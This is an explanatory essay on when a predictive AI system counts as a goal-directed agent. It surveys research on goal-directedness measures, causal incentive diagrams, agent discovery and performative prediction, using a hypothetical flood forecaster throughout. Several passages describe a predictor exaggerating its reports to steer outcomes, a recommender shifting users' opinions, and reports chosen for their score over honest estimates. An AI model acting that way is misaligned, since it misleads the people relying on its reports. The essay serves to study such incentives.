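An observer who knows a system's goal, and knows that the system maximises it, may still be unable to predict what the system will do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much such an observer can predict. They assume that the system picks whatever has the highest expected utility according to an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the setting where the observer watched the system. They call the second assumption grounding. A grounded model may still be wrong about why those results occur.

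Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The results also depend on blood pressure, which is good in 40 per cent of patients. Among all patients on A, 20 per cent have good blood pressure and a good result, and another 20 per cent have good blood pressure and a bad result. On B, the 40 per cent with good blood pressure all have a good result. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients on a second drug, which gives everybody good blood pressure.

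One internal model that fits every observation implies that B will work for 80 per cent of the new patients and A for 20 per cent, so a system with that model recommends B. Another model fits the observations equally well but implies that B will work for 40 per cent and A for 80 per cent, so a system with that model recommends A. The observer can't tell which model the system has.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. In the simple case with two possible results and no further information about the patient, the observer can rule out treatment $d^*$ if and only if some other treatment $d$ satisfies

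$$P_d(z,\text{good}) + P_{d^*}(z,\text{bad}) > 1,$$

where $z$ is the condition that the new setting imposes, here good blood pressure. The patients who already had good blood pressure show what each treatment does under that condition. The others show nothing about it, so the observer has to allow for the worst case, in which $d$ fails all of them and $d^*$ helps all of them. The condition holds if $d$ still comes out ahead. To rule out A in the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. To rule out B, it is 0.2 + 0 = 0.2. Neither is above 1, so both treatments remain possible. If good blood pressure had been much more common, the two terms for ruling out A might have been 0.8 and 0.5, and the observer could have been certain that the system wouldn't recommend A.

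The theorem concerns settings where somebody fixes a variable at a certain value, so it doesn't apply directly to a town that starts to act on flood reports. The difficulty is similar, though, and probably worse. The forecaster's records all predate the town's response, so they contain no example of the situation in which manipulation would be possible. Bellot and colleagues also let the observer assume that the system has a world model and uses it to maximise a known utility. Nobody has shown either of those things about the forecaster.

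### Attributions that compress and predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can attribute beliefs and desires to something even if there is no unique hidden goal behind its behaviour. When we take what he called the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and predict that it will do what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires. We could instead predict its behaviour from physical laws and its make-up (the physical stance), or by assuming that it will work as its makers intended (the design stance). Dennett held that the intentional stance is justified when it is useful for predicting behaviour.

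In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", Dennett tied this to compression. A pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list. Suppose the forecaster's display can show only eleven values (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1). A plain list of a hundred reports takes $100 \times \log_2 11$, or about 346 bits. The trivial utility function has to contain that whole list, so it is no shorter, and it doesn't predict the report on day 101. An observer with a good flood model of their own can replace the list with the sentence "it reports the probability of a flood".

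The forecaster's reports follow a real pattern, but it is less clear that the pattern involves a goal. The description "It chooses the report with the highest expected quadratic score" gives the same hundred reports, but it is longer and adds a step that never changes the answer. Similarly, anyone who knows the temperature can predict a thermometer's reading, and they gain nothing by adding that the thermometer wants to be right. In both cases, the compression comes from knowing about the world and what the instrument is for, which is the design stance.

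### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A device, in their terms, is something that an observer describes directly by a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent is something that an observer describes by the function it optimises. The observer starts out with equal confidence in both hypotheses. Let $M_d$ be the probability that the whole family of device descriptions gives to the outputs $y$, given the inputs $x$, and let $M_g$ be the same for the family of agent descriptions. Bayes' rule then gives

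$$P(\text{agent}\mid y,x)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}.$$

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, the triangle's next move depends on its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. In the agent descriptions, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons, with some rate of error.

In one run, the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon. The negative log-probability of its path is 18.16 under the device family and 11.31 under the agent family. The difference of 6.85 gives odds of $e^{6.85}$, or about 940 to 1, in favour of an agent. When the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, the odds are hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device. An agent doesn't have to be efficient. A triangle that takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough,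 is still classified as an agent with near certainty. A triangle that moves at random has a probability of only 0.08 of being an agent.

The test also gives sensible answers to some older puzzles. Newton's laws directly predict a falling stone's parabolic path, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves that path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe by its goal. A mechanical description is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Orseau and colleagues point out that this holds even when the network only reacts to the board and doesn't search ahead.

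The flood forecaster looks rather like the AlphaGo network, which ought to worry anyone who wants to use the test on predictors. The agent descriptions in this framework come with a model of the environment and a planning calculation, and they pay only for the utility function. A device description has to spell out the whole rule from readings to reports. On those terms the forecaster is very likely to count as an agent, because the agent family gets the hydrology free. If device descriptions may use the same flood model, "report the probability" fits equally well and is shorter. Suppose that the extra clause about choosing the best score takes 20 bits, and that each additional bit halves a description's starting probability. The device then wins by $2^{20}$, or about a million to one, and further accurate reports won't change the odds. Orseau and colleagues leave the design stance out of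 their comparison, and it is the design stance that would supply this rival description. (They do notice a related imbalance in one version of the test, where agents get part of their planning free, and suggest a heavier penalty on utility functions to make up for it.)

### Measuring how far behaviour fits a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, keep Dennett's criterion but treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming it optimises a given utility function than by guessing at random.

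To calculate it, the observer needs to know what behaviour a utility function predicts at each level of competence. For each expected utility that a system could attain, the observer takes the most random policy that attains it, so as to assume nothing else about the system. For a single decision $d$ made on evidence $s$, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]}}.$$

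At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the policy picks the best option more and more reliably. If the system's actual policy is $\pi$ and it has $n$ options, its goal-directedness towards $U$ is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log \pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\tfrac1n\Big].$$

In the paper's main example, a mouse observes whether cheese is to its left or right, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting $\beta$ also gives an 80 per cent chance of moving towards the cheese. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. A mouse that always turns left scores 0 for cheese because, although its behaviour is perfectly predictable, assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help to predict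 it.

The goal that scores highest on the measure may not be the one the designers had in mind. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a small grid with a cliff, and varied the number of squares that earned a reward. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, because more policies would have done well by accident. It rose slightly, to 18.9, with four. When they searched over many utility functions instead, the score stayed above 32 throughout. The policies always headed for the nearest reward squares, so a narrower goal than the real one described them better.

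### The forecaster's score

MacDermott and colleagues don't work through a forecaster, but two of their results settle the main question. A system gets the maximum score, $\log n$ per decision, if it always takes the uniquely best of $n$ options. It scores zero for any utility function it cannot affect, because all policies then do equally well and the most random one is no better than guessing.

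Suppose the right flood probability is 0.7 on half of all mornings and 0.2 on the other half, and the forecaster always reports the right probability on the eleven-value display. The forecaster's scores for four utility functions are as follows.

| Utility function | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|
| Quadratic score | 2.40 |
| Linear score | 0.35 |
| Quadratic score, plus 100 for every flood | 2.40 |
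| 1 for a flood, 0 for a dry day | 0 |

The forecaster is as directed as possible at matching its report to the river, but not at all directed at the river itself. The mouse example has the same structure, since the mouse can match its move to the position of the cheese but can't move the cheese. 2.40 is $\log 11$, or 3.46 bits, which is exactly the saving per morning in the compression example. Any other strictly proper score that stays finite would also give 2.40, while the linear score does much worse because this forecaster never reports 0 or 1.

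The difference between the first row and the last matters for the argument that a predictor will manipulate the world. The 2.40 measures how well the forecaster fits its report to the river, in a setting where it can't change the river to fit its report. It isn't evidence that the forecaster would change the river if it could, though someone who hears that the forecaster is "highly goal-directed towards accuracy" may think it is.

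The third row shows why the zero shouldn't be too reassuring. Neither the reports nor the measure can distinguish a forecaster that is indifferent to floods from one that wants a flood but has no way to cause it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

If reports can have later effects, the measure yields a useful test. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when a decision can affect a distant target only through some intermediate variables, the system's score for those variables must be at least as high as its score for the target. Take the forecaster that exaggerates on Monday so that the town will buy more gauges, and suppose gauge purchases are the only link between Monday's report and next year's accuracy. If the score for gauge purchases is zero over all utility functions that depend on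 them, the score for next year's accuracy must also be zero, and an observer can establish this without waiting a year.

All of these results depend on which variables the observer includes. If the observer allows a rich enough class of utility functions, any system that always gives the same output in the same situation gets the maximum score with respect to its own outputs, as in the trivial construction. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's directedness towards the text it produces wouldn't be very insightful. Their remedy is to use target variables that exclude the system's own actions. The mouse easily meets this requirement, because getting the cheese is an event in the world. The forecaster is a more awkward case, because the only target for which it scores above zero is a comparison between its report and the river. The observer added that comparison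 to the diagram, and nobody needs to compute it after deployment.

### Is usefulness a fact about the system?

A critic could accept every number so far and still object that they only measure how convenient the description is for an observer. Whether I find it useful to think of a forecaster as wanting accuracy seems to be a fact about me rather than about the forecaster.

Work on agents and devices gives this a good deal of support. Orseau and colleagues call the question "observer-relative" and think the answer depends on the observer's background knowledge. In one of their runs, the triangle sets off towards one balloon and then changes course for another. If the observer considers only agents with one fixed goal, the path has a negative log-probability of 92.1 under the agent family and 64.5 under the device family, so the observer classifies the triangle as a device. If the observer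 also considers agents that can switch goals, the agent family's figure for the same path drops to 30.3, and the observer classifies the triangle as an agent, with odds of more than a hundred trillion to one.

The attribution is less informative to an observer with unlimited computing power, who can describe any agent as a device by adding a fixed piece of code that does the agent's planning. The agent description's advantage over the device description is therefore at most the length of that code, however long the observer watches. The intentional stance is useful to most human observers mainly because they can't run the whole calculation.

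I think the objection is overstated. The result depends on which variables and descriptions an observer considers, but it isn't a matter of opinion, because two observers who agree on those will get the same number. For example, they will both find that the forecaster gets 2.40 for the quadratic score and 0.35 for the linear one.

A better objection is that the score may reflect the surroundings rather than the system. Suppose someone paints "Chance of flood: 0" on a board and hangs it beside a riverbed that is always dry. If we treat the message as a choice among eleven reports, it is uniquely best every morning, so the board also scores 2.40. In the forecaster's valley, the board's score would fall to about 0.13, and even that would come from doing worse than chance, which the measure counts in the same way as doing better. The forecaster would keep its score through many changes in the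 weather that would sharply lower the board's. An observer who has watched only one setting can't tell them apart by the score.

MacDermott and colleagues see this weakness. They note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a small difference takes them into different situations, and they suggest that repeating the measurement after deliberate changes to the environment might separate true goals from accidental ones. They also think that examining a network's internal workings could eventually do better than watching its behaviour. (Whether a system would have learned to behave differently if its outputs had had different effects is a further test, which "When does a report count as an action?" takes up.)

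For the flood forecaster, the informative change is to let the town open its relief channel in response to the display. A program that only estimates the risk and one that searches for the best-scoring report would then start to give different reports.

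## When does a report count as an action?

The flood forecaster's report affects the river once the town opens its relief channel in response to the display, but this effect alone doesn't make the report an action. A printed table of the same reports would affect the river in the same way if the town consulted it every morning, and few people would say the table was doing anything.

It is less obvious what else a report needs to count as an action. One proposal is based on what the output can influence, another on whether the system would behave differently if that influence changed, and a third on how the system learned. The proposals give different answers for some systems similar to the forecaster.

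### Which variables the report can influence

A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects in which some nodes are decisions and some are utilities. An arrow normally means that one variable influences another, but an arrow into a decision node means that the decision-maker can see the variable at the arrow's start before deciding.

The forecaster's diagram has five nodes: the weather, the evidence from the gauges, the report, the outcome (flood or no flood) and the score. The weather influences the evidence and the outcome, so it has an arrow to each. The evidence has an arrow to the report, which is the decision node. The report and the outcome each have an arrow to the score, which is the utility node. No arrow runs from the report to the outcome, because every flood in the training records happened before the forecaster existed. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal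 Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws supervised learning (training on examples that come with the right answers) in much the same way.

Anyone who draws the report as a decision node has already assumed that it is a choice, so the diagram can't settle that question. It can show what a chooser in the forecaster's position would have reason to influence. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive for this purpose. A chooser has such an incentive on a variable $X$, given evidence $e$, if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$

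$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid e]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid e].$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary expected utility. On the left, $X$ takes the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, while everything else follows from the original decision. This isolates the part of the decision's effect on utility that goes through $X$.

On Tuesday, when the flood probability was 0.7, the best report was 0.7, with an expected quadratic score of 0.58. Let $d$ be a report of 0.9. To compute the left-hand side, we let the river behave as it would have after a report of 0.9, but score the report of 0.7. The river behaves the same after either report, so the expected score is still 0.58, and there is no control incentive on the flood.

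Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. The forecaster's diagram has an arrow from outcome to score but none from report to outcome, so it allows no control incentive on the outcome.

The forecaster would still benefit from controlling the river. If it had a switch that made the river flood or stay in its banks, it could maximise its score by using the switch and reporting the result with certainty, which would score 1 instead of 0.58. Everitt and colleagues call this benefit the value of control, and it doesn't require a path from the decision to the river. Earlier work didn't separate this from a control incentive. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) used the term "intervention incentive" for any variable that an agent would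 gain by changing, even one beyond its reach, such as gravity, which we may wish were weaker although we can't change it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises that definition for overstating the incentives that shape behaviour. The flood forecaster has an intervention incentive on the river under the older definition but no control incentive under the newer one, so whether a predictor has "an incentive to influence the world" can depend on the definition being used.

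A report needs more than an effect to count as an action. Suppose a high report always leads a riverside school to close. The best report then has a predictable effect on the school, but the closure doesn't affect the score, so someone choosing reports for their score has no reason to cause it.

A designer could intervene at two points on this path, and Stuart Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle" always uses one or the other. After each question, a random draw decides whether people read the answer. If they do, the system earns nothing for it; otherwise they keep it hidden and later score it against the truth. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* analyses this as a way to ensure that the system lacks the ability to influence the world whenever it has an incentive to do so.

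These results depend on drawing the right diagram. Few people would have thought to draw an arrow from a player's moves in a Super Mario game to the code the game runs, but one player found a sequence of moves that makes the game run arbitrary code. The results also describe perfect maximisers. A path in the diagram makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the effects may cancel.

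A further difficulty is that the forecaster's training diagram has no arrow from report to outcome, whereas its deployment diagram gains one once the town reads the display. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues hold that a supervised system goes on acting as if its answers didn't affect the outcome, whether or not they do. They call a deployed system's utility "a kind of fiction", since a frozen program receives no reward, but argue that the fiction still predicts how it behaves. If they are right, the training diagram is the one to use. This is an assumption about what training produces, though, and the diagram can't confirm it. (See "Does training for accuracy produce a system that pursues accuracy?")

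### Whether the system would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to replace the modeller's assumption with an experiment. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

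This gives a different result from the compression test that Orseau and colleagues used to distinguish agents from devices. Kenton and colleagues object that the compression test depends only on what a system actually does, so it may wrongly classify an accidentally ideal system as an agent. The test is also of little use when a system makes a single yes-or-no decision, because the behaviour is already about as short as any description of it.

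The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left gets it 30 per cent. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, the mouse starts going left. The mouse also changes direction if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

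The mouse adapts to changes in both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. When the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, changes to the ice no longer alter its policy. Changes to the cheese alter its policy in the original set-up, and no further consequence of getting the cheese is needed to explain this. The experimenter also checks that the mouse stops responding when its choice has no effects at all. From these tests, Kenton and colleagues' procedure labels the mouse's choice as the decision and the cheese as the utility, without assuming either in advance.

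The mouse needs a chance to find out about each change. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition under the name "functional agency" and makes this requirement explicit. Its test is what a system would do if it were aware that its decisions had different effects. The name is meant to leave aside whether the system has experiences.

The flood forecaster has no way to find out, because its internal numbers are frozen and its rule for turning readings into reports stays the same whatever happens in the valley. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat and of most policies that engineers train by reinforcement learning and then freeze. But they add that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known its output would run a cooler, and that a training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They therefore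 count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, and they count the reinforcement learning process as one too. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

For the forecaster, the answer depends on which change we make and which records the engineers use when they retrain it.

| Change | Frozen forecaster's rule | Rule after retraining on the old records | Rule after retraining on new records |
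|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers switch to the linear score | Same | Different | Different |
| Dredging makes floods rarer | Same | Same | Different |
| The town opens its channel after high reports | Same | Same | Different |

The training process adapts to a new scoring rule, so the process and its product together meet Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, with the score as their utility. The last row matters more for manipulation, and in that case the old records don't affect the rule because they contain no information about the town's response.

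Even the change in the bottom right-hand corner is weak evidence of steering. If the channel prevents many floods after heavy rain, the new records will show fewer floods on wet days, and the retrained forecaster will give lower reports for those days. It has adapted to an effect of the earlier reports as it would adapt to dredging, by following the frequency of floods. Kenton and colleagues suggest adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence, but a system can pass this version of the test without selecting any report for its effect on the river. An observer would also need to check whether the new reports match the new frequencies or depart from them in a direction that raises the score.

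Another theorem about adaptation has a similar limit. Levine describes a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about a system that learns of each change to its environment and responds with a nearly optimal policy. If it does this across a wide enough range of changes, an observer who knows its utility function can infer an approximate causal model of the environment from its choices. If a forecaster stayed accurate through dredging, new dams and broken gauges, the observer could infer such a model of the river from its forecasts. But the theorem assumes that decisions don't alter the environmental variables that determine utility, so it wouldn't show that the forecaster had a model of its own influence.

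Including the creation process also makes the definition very broad. A carpenter would have cut a doorstop differently for a different door, so the doorstop and the carpenter together meet it. This is unsurprising, since the carpenter would have met it alone. The claim about the forecaster is more informative when an automatic training procedure does the adapting, because the engineers may not know which features of the environment the procedure has responded to.

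Kenton and colleagues' experiments can also reveal influence that an ordinary influence diagram misses. Everitt, Carey and colleagues had considered a recommender that shows people posts and earns a reward for clicks. Posts change users' opinions, which affect what they click, so the recommender has an incentive to change those opinions, perhaps by showing posts that stir strong emotions and make the next click easier to predict. They proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, which removes the path through the changed opinions.

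Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how the separate model was trained. If its training data came from users whose opinions had already shifted in response to posts, its predictions include the effects of that shift. A change in how posts affect people would then change the predictions, and so the recommender's policy, although the diagram shows no path through opinions. (The 2021 paper had warned that the predictions must concern the original user.) The same could happen to the flood forecaster if the last ten of its thirty years of records came from a town that was reading an older forecaster. Those records would already reflect how the town reacts to reports, so the missing arrow from report to outcome would be misleading.

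A predictor can also be part of an agent. In actor-critic learning, one component (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another (the actor) takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic is trained only to minimize the squared error between its predictions and the rewards. Kenton and colleagues show that someone who models the critic as the only agent may conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings. But the two components together do influence them, because the actor takes whichever action the critic rates highest. A forecaster that reported the expected damage for each gate setting of a dam would work the same way if a controller always chose the setting with the lowest figure. The forecaster would still be trained only for accuracy, but the controller would use its forecasts to choose settings for their consequences.

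Whether a report counts as a decision also depends on which variables the observer includes in the diagram. If the dam controller's diagram includes the water level in the town but leaves out flood damage, the procedure will identify the water level as what the controller values for its own sake. If the forecaster's diagram leaves out the score, the report has no effects in the diagram, and the procedure won't label it as a decision. Kenton and colleagues accept that these labels depend on the choice of variables.

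### How the system learned

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) looks at the system's past instead. He starts from Fred Dretske's account of action. Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. Dretske counts the pecking as an action because the bird has an internal state that correlates with seeing red pellets, it learns to peck when it is in that state, and it learns this partly because the state correlates with red pellets.

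Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts images into a thousand categories, meets the same conditions. During training, it receives an image, gives each category a probability, and then receives the correct label, which the training procedure uses to adjust the network's weights. The network develops an internal pattern that leads it to output "panda", and training gives the pattern this effect because the pattern tends to occur when the image shows a panda. Butlin thinks it implausible that AlexNet is an agent, since it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

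He contrasts it with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Nobody tells DQN the correct move. It maintains an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after each move it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

$$R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a).$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action that currently looks best in $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards.

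Suppose a player in a corridor can either pick up a coin worth 2, ending the game, or fetch a key worth nothing and use it to open a chest worth 10 on its next move. All estimates start at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each update corrects the whole error. The first time the player fetches the key and opens the chest, the estimate for opening the chest rises to 10, but the estimate for fetching the key stays at 0. The second time, the update for fetching the key is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so its estimate rises to 9. The player now prefers the key to the coin because the key lets it open the chest.

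Butlin calls his account the instrumental view. On this view, a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning.
2. That process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it serves to increase some form of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

DQN meets both conditions. AlexNet meets only the first, because its labels don't affect which training images it receives. The flood forecaster also fails the second condition. Wednesday's gauge readings are already recorded when training adjusts Tuesday's report, and the loss compares that report only with Tuesday's river. Butlin adds that even if AlexNet's outputs affected later inputs, its learning method couldn't take advantage of this. The same should be true of a forecaster that engineers retrain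 every year by the same method in a town that reacts to its reports.

The engineers could instead reward the forecaster for its total accuracy over a year and let it learn by trial and error in the town. The better scores from new gauges could then raise the estimated value of Monday's exaggerated report, just as the chest raised the value of the key. On Butlin's view, that report would be an action.

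Butlin's condition may be too narrow for the question about predictors. He says that systems for multi-armed bandit problems, which repeatedly choose among options with unknown average rewards, are generally not agents. In these problems, the system's choices don't change the situation it faces next. A forecaster might learn by trial and error which report scores best each day, in a town where the report affects that day's flood and nothing later. It could learn to pick reports for their effect on the river. But each day is a separate bandit problem, so its reports seem not to count as actions for Butlin. The case does meet Everitt, Carey and colleagues' path condition, because the report affects the score through the outcome.

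Butlin also disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about whether a system is still an agent after it stops learning. Kenton and colleagues hold that a frozen game player is generally not an agent by itself, because it no longer adapts. Butlin thinks it still is, because its moves result from a process that was sensitive to their later value.

Butlin's hardest case is a supervised copy of DQN. Engineers record which move DQN makes in every situation and train a second network to reproduce those moves from the screen, so the two networks play identically. Butlin holds that the copy isn't an agent, because its training only rewarded matching the recorded move. Later rewards explain why DQN's moves were in the data, but the copy's learning process never used information about those rewards.

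One objection is that history shouldn't matter if present dispositions are the same. Philosophers illustrate this with the "swampman", an exact replica of a living person that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that the swampman would not immediately be an agent. He argues that an account based only on what happens at the moment of output has trouble separating AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. He also wants agency to involve standards of success, which he thinks history can supply. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts survived by doing so. AlexNet has the function of classifying images, whereas DQN has a goal because its training selected whole sequences of behaviour for the reward they brought. On this account, the flood forecaster can malfunction without failing at anything it was trying to do.

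This is a reasonable way to distinguish functions from goals, but a poor guide to what a system will do next. Suppose engineers make a supervised copy of the forecaster that learned to exaggerate on Mondays. The copy exaggerates too, and the town buys just as many gauges. If the town stopped buying gauges, an original still learning from reward could unlearn the exaggeration, while the copy would keep reproducing its recorded examples. But that difference comes from the learning procedures still attached to the two programs. Two frozen programs with identical internal numbers will behave identically in every situation, whatever their histories.

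History can still be good evidence about dispositions that nobody has tested. If one of two programs learned from the town's reactions, that is a reason to expect them to differ in a town that reacts. (Butlin also applies his view to language models, which "What do these attributions say about language models?" takes up.)

### Believing as an act

Philosophers have a related dispute about people. Epistemic decision theory treats a person's degrees of belief as options and their accuracy as the utility, so rational beliefs are those with the best expected accuracy. The same translation lets us describe the flood forecaster as a utility maximiser. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves tests the theory with cases in which what someone believes affects what is true.

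In the Imps case, Emily is walking through a garden and plainly sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and each may come out to play in a moment. They can read her mind, and if her degree of belief that there is a child in front of her is $x$, each of the ten will come out with probability $1-x/2$. That probability is $1/2$ if she is certain the child is there and $1$ if she is certain there is no child. Emily knows all this.

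Suppose we measure inaccuracy by squared error, summed over all eleven children. If Emily fully believes in the child she can see, her error about that child is 0. The best she can do for each of the other ten is to believe to degree 0.5 that it will come out, which gives an error of 0.25 per child and 2.5 in total. If she fully disbelieves in the visible child, her error about that child is 1, but she can be certain, correctly, that the other ten will come out, so her total error is also 1. An agent who cares only about the consequences for accuracy must therefore disbelieve in a child she can plainly see.

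Partial belief doesn't help. With $n$ children in the summerhouse, Emily's expected total error is

$$(1-x)^2+n\,\frac{x}{2}\Big(1-\frac{x}{2}\Big)=1+\Big(\frac{n}{4}-1\Big)(2x-x^2).$$

The factor $2x-x^2$ increases from 0 to 1 as $x$ does. Full disbelief is best if there are more than four children in the summerhouse, full belief is best if there are fewer, and every degree of belief does equally well if there are exactly four. What Emily should believe about the child in front of her depends on how many children are in another building, which looks absurd.

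Squared error is strictly proper, but a strictly proper score favours honest belief only if the belief doesn't affect what it is scored on. Emily's belief affects how the ten other children behave, which in turn affects her total accuracy. She gives up accuracy on one question to gain more elsewhere, as the forecaster does when it exaggerates on Monday to get better gauges.

People mostly can't choose their beliefs in this way, but the problem remains. The theory ranks Emily's possible states of belief, and it ranks the absurd one highest whether or not she can adopt it at will.

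Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein reply in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2019) that the theory should evaluate beliefs and acts differently. A good act changes the world for the better, while a good belief fits the world as it is and isn't a tool for making the world easier to describe. Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list illustrates the difference. A shopper whose basket doesn't match his list should change what is in the basket. A detective who follows him and writes down what he buys should correct her record if it doesn't match the basket.

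Disbelieving in the visible child improves Emily's accuracy only if we count the effect of her disbelief on whether the other ten children come out. Suppose instead that their behaviour doesn't depend on her beliefs. If each has an even chance of coming out, believing in the visible child and giving each of the others 0.5 has an expected error of 2.5. Disbelieving in the visible child and being certain that the others will come out has an expected error of 1 + 10 × 0.5, or 6. If the ten are certain to come out, these same beliefs have an error of 1, but Emily could reduce this to 0 by also believing in the child she sees.

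This explains why Emily's disbelief seems so unreasonable, but it faces at least two difficulties. If accuracy is the fundamental good in this area, why shouldn't a belief get credit for producing more of it? Konek and Levinstein's distinction allows that taking a pill that caused the disbelief could be the best act for the sake of accuracy, even though the resulting belief would be bad. A defender then needs to explain why fit matters more than total accuracy when we judge beliefs, and can't do so simply by saying that accuracy is good.

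The other difficulty is that the world may not be settled independently of the belief. Greaves describes a man about to leap over a chasm whose chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Whatever his confidence is, it matches his chances, so the instruction to fit the world as it is doesn't tell him how confident to be. (The equivalent problem for reports is the subject of "What changes when a report affects the outcome it predicts?")

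For an artificial predictor, belief and report can also differ. Konek and Levinstein's argument concerns what a rational believer should believe, not what a program will output if its designers built it to search for the report with the highest total score. If the children in Emily's garden reacted to a display instead of to her thoughts, such a program could correctly estimate that there is a child on the grass and still report that there isn't. As far as its engineers know, the flood forecaster has no such search between its estimate and its display. If training had produced one inside the network, the number on the screen would be an action in the sense that matters for manipulation.

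## What changes when a report affects the outcome it predicts?

Estimating a risk and searching for the best-scoring report produce different reports only when people react to them. Suppose a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce predictions that change what they predict, which it calls "performative". This section uses the plainer name "influencing report".

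A report's influence can also make its prediction less accurate. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures. If the measures work, the forecast looks wrong in hindsight. The flood forecaster faces the same problem when the town opens its relief channel after high reports.

Suppose that when a predictor reports probability $p$ for an event, the event then has probability $f(p)$. If nobody reacts to the report, $f$ is constant. A fixed point is a report with $f(p)=p$, so it is accurate once the predictor has made it. If $f$ is continuous, there is at least one fixed point, because $f(0)$ can't be below 0 and $f(1)$ can't be above 1, so the graph of $f$ has to meet the diagonal. There may be several, and then the instruction "report the true probability" doesn't determine which one to report.

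### A bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run is

$$f(p)=p-1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the newspaper reports any of these, it turns out to be right. The paper gives the function and the fixed points, but not the scores in the following table, which come from putting $f(p)$ into the quadratic and logarithmic scores from earlier.

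| Report | Probability of a run after the report | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.844 | −0.316 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | −0.325 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | −0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | −0.325 |
| 0.97 | 0.936 | 0.878 | **−0.252** |
| 1 | 0.946 | **0.892** | −∞ |

The score-optimal report is the one with the highest expected score when its effect on the outcome is taken into account. Under the quadratic score, this report is 1, which is too high because the probability of a run after that report is 94.6 per cent. Under the logarithmic score, it is about 0.97, which is also slightly too high.

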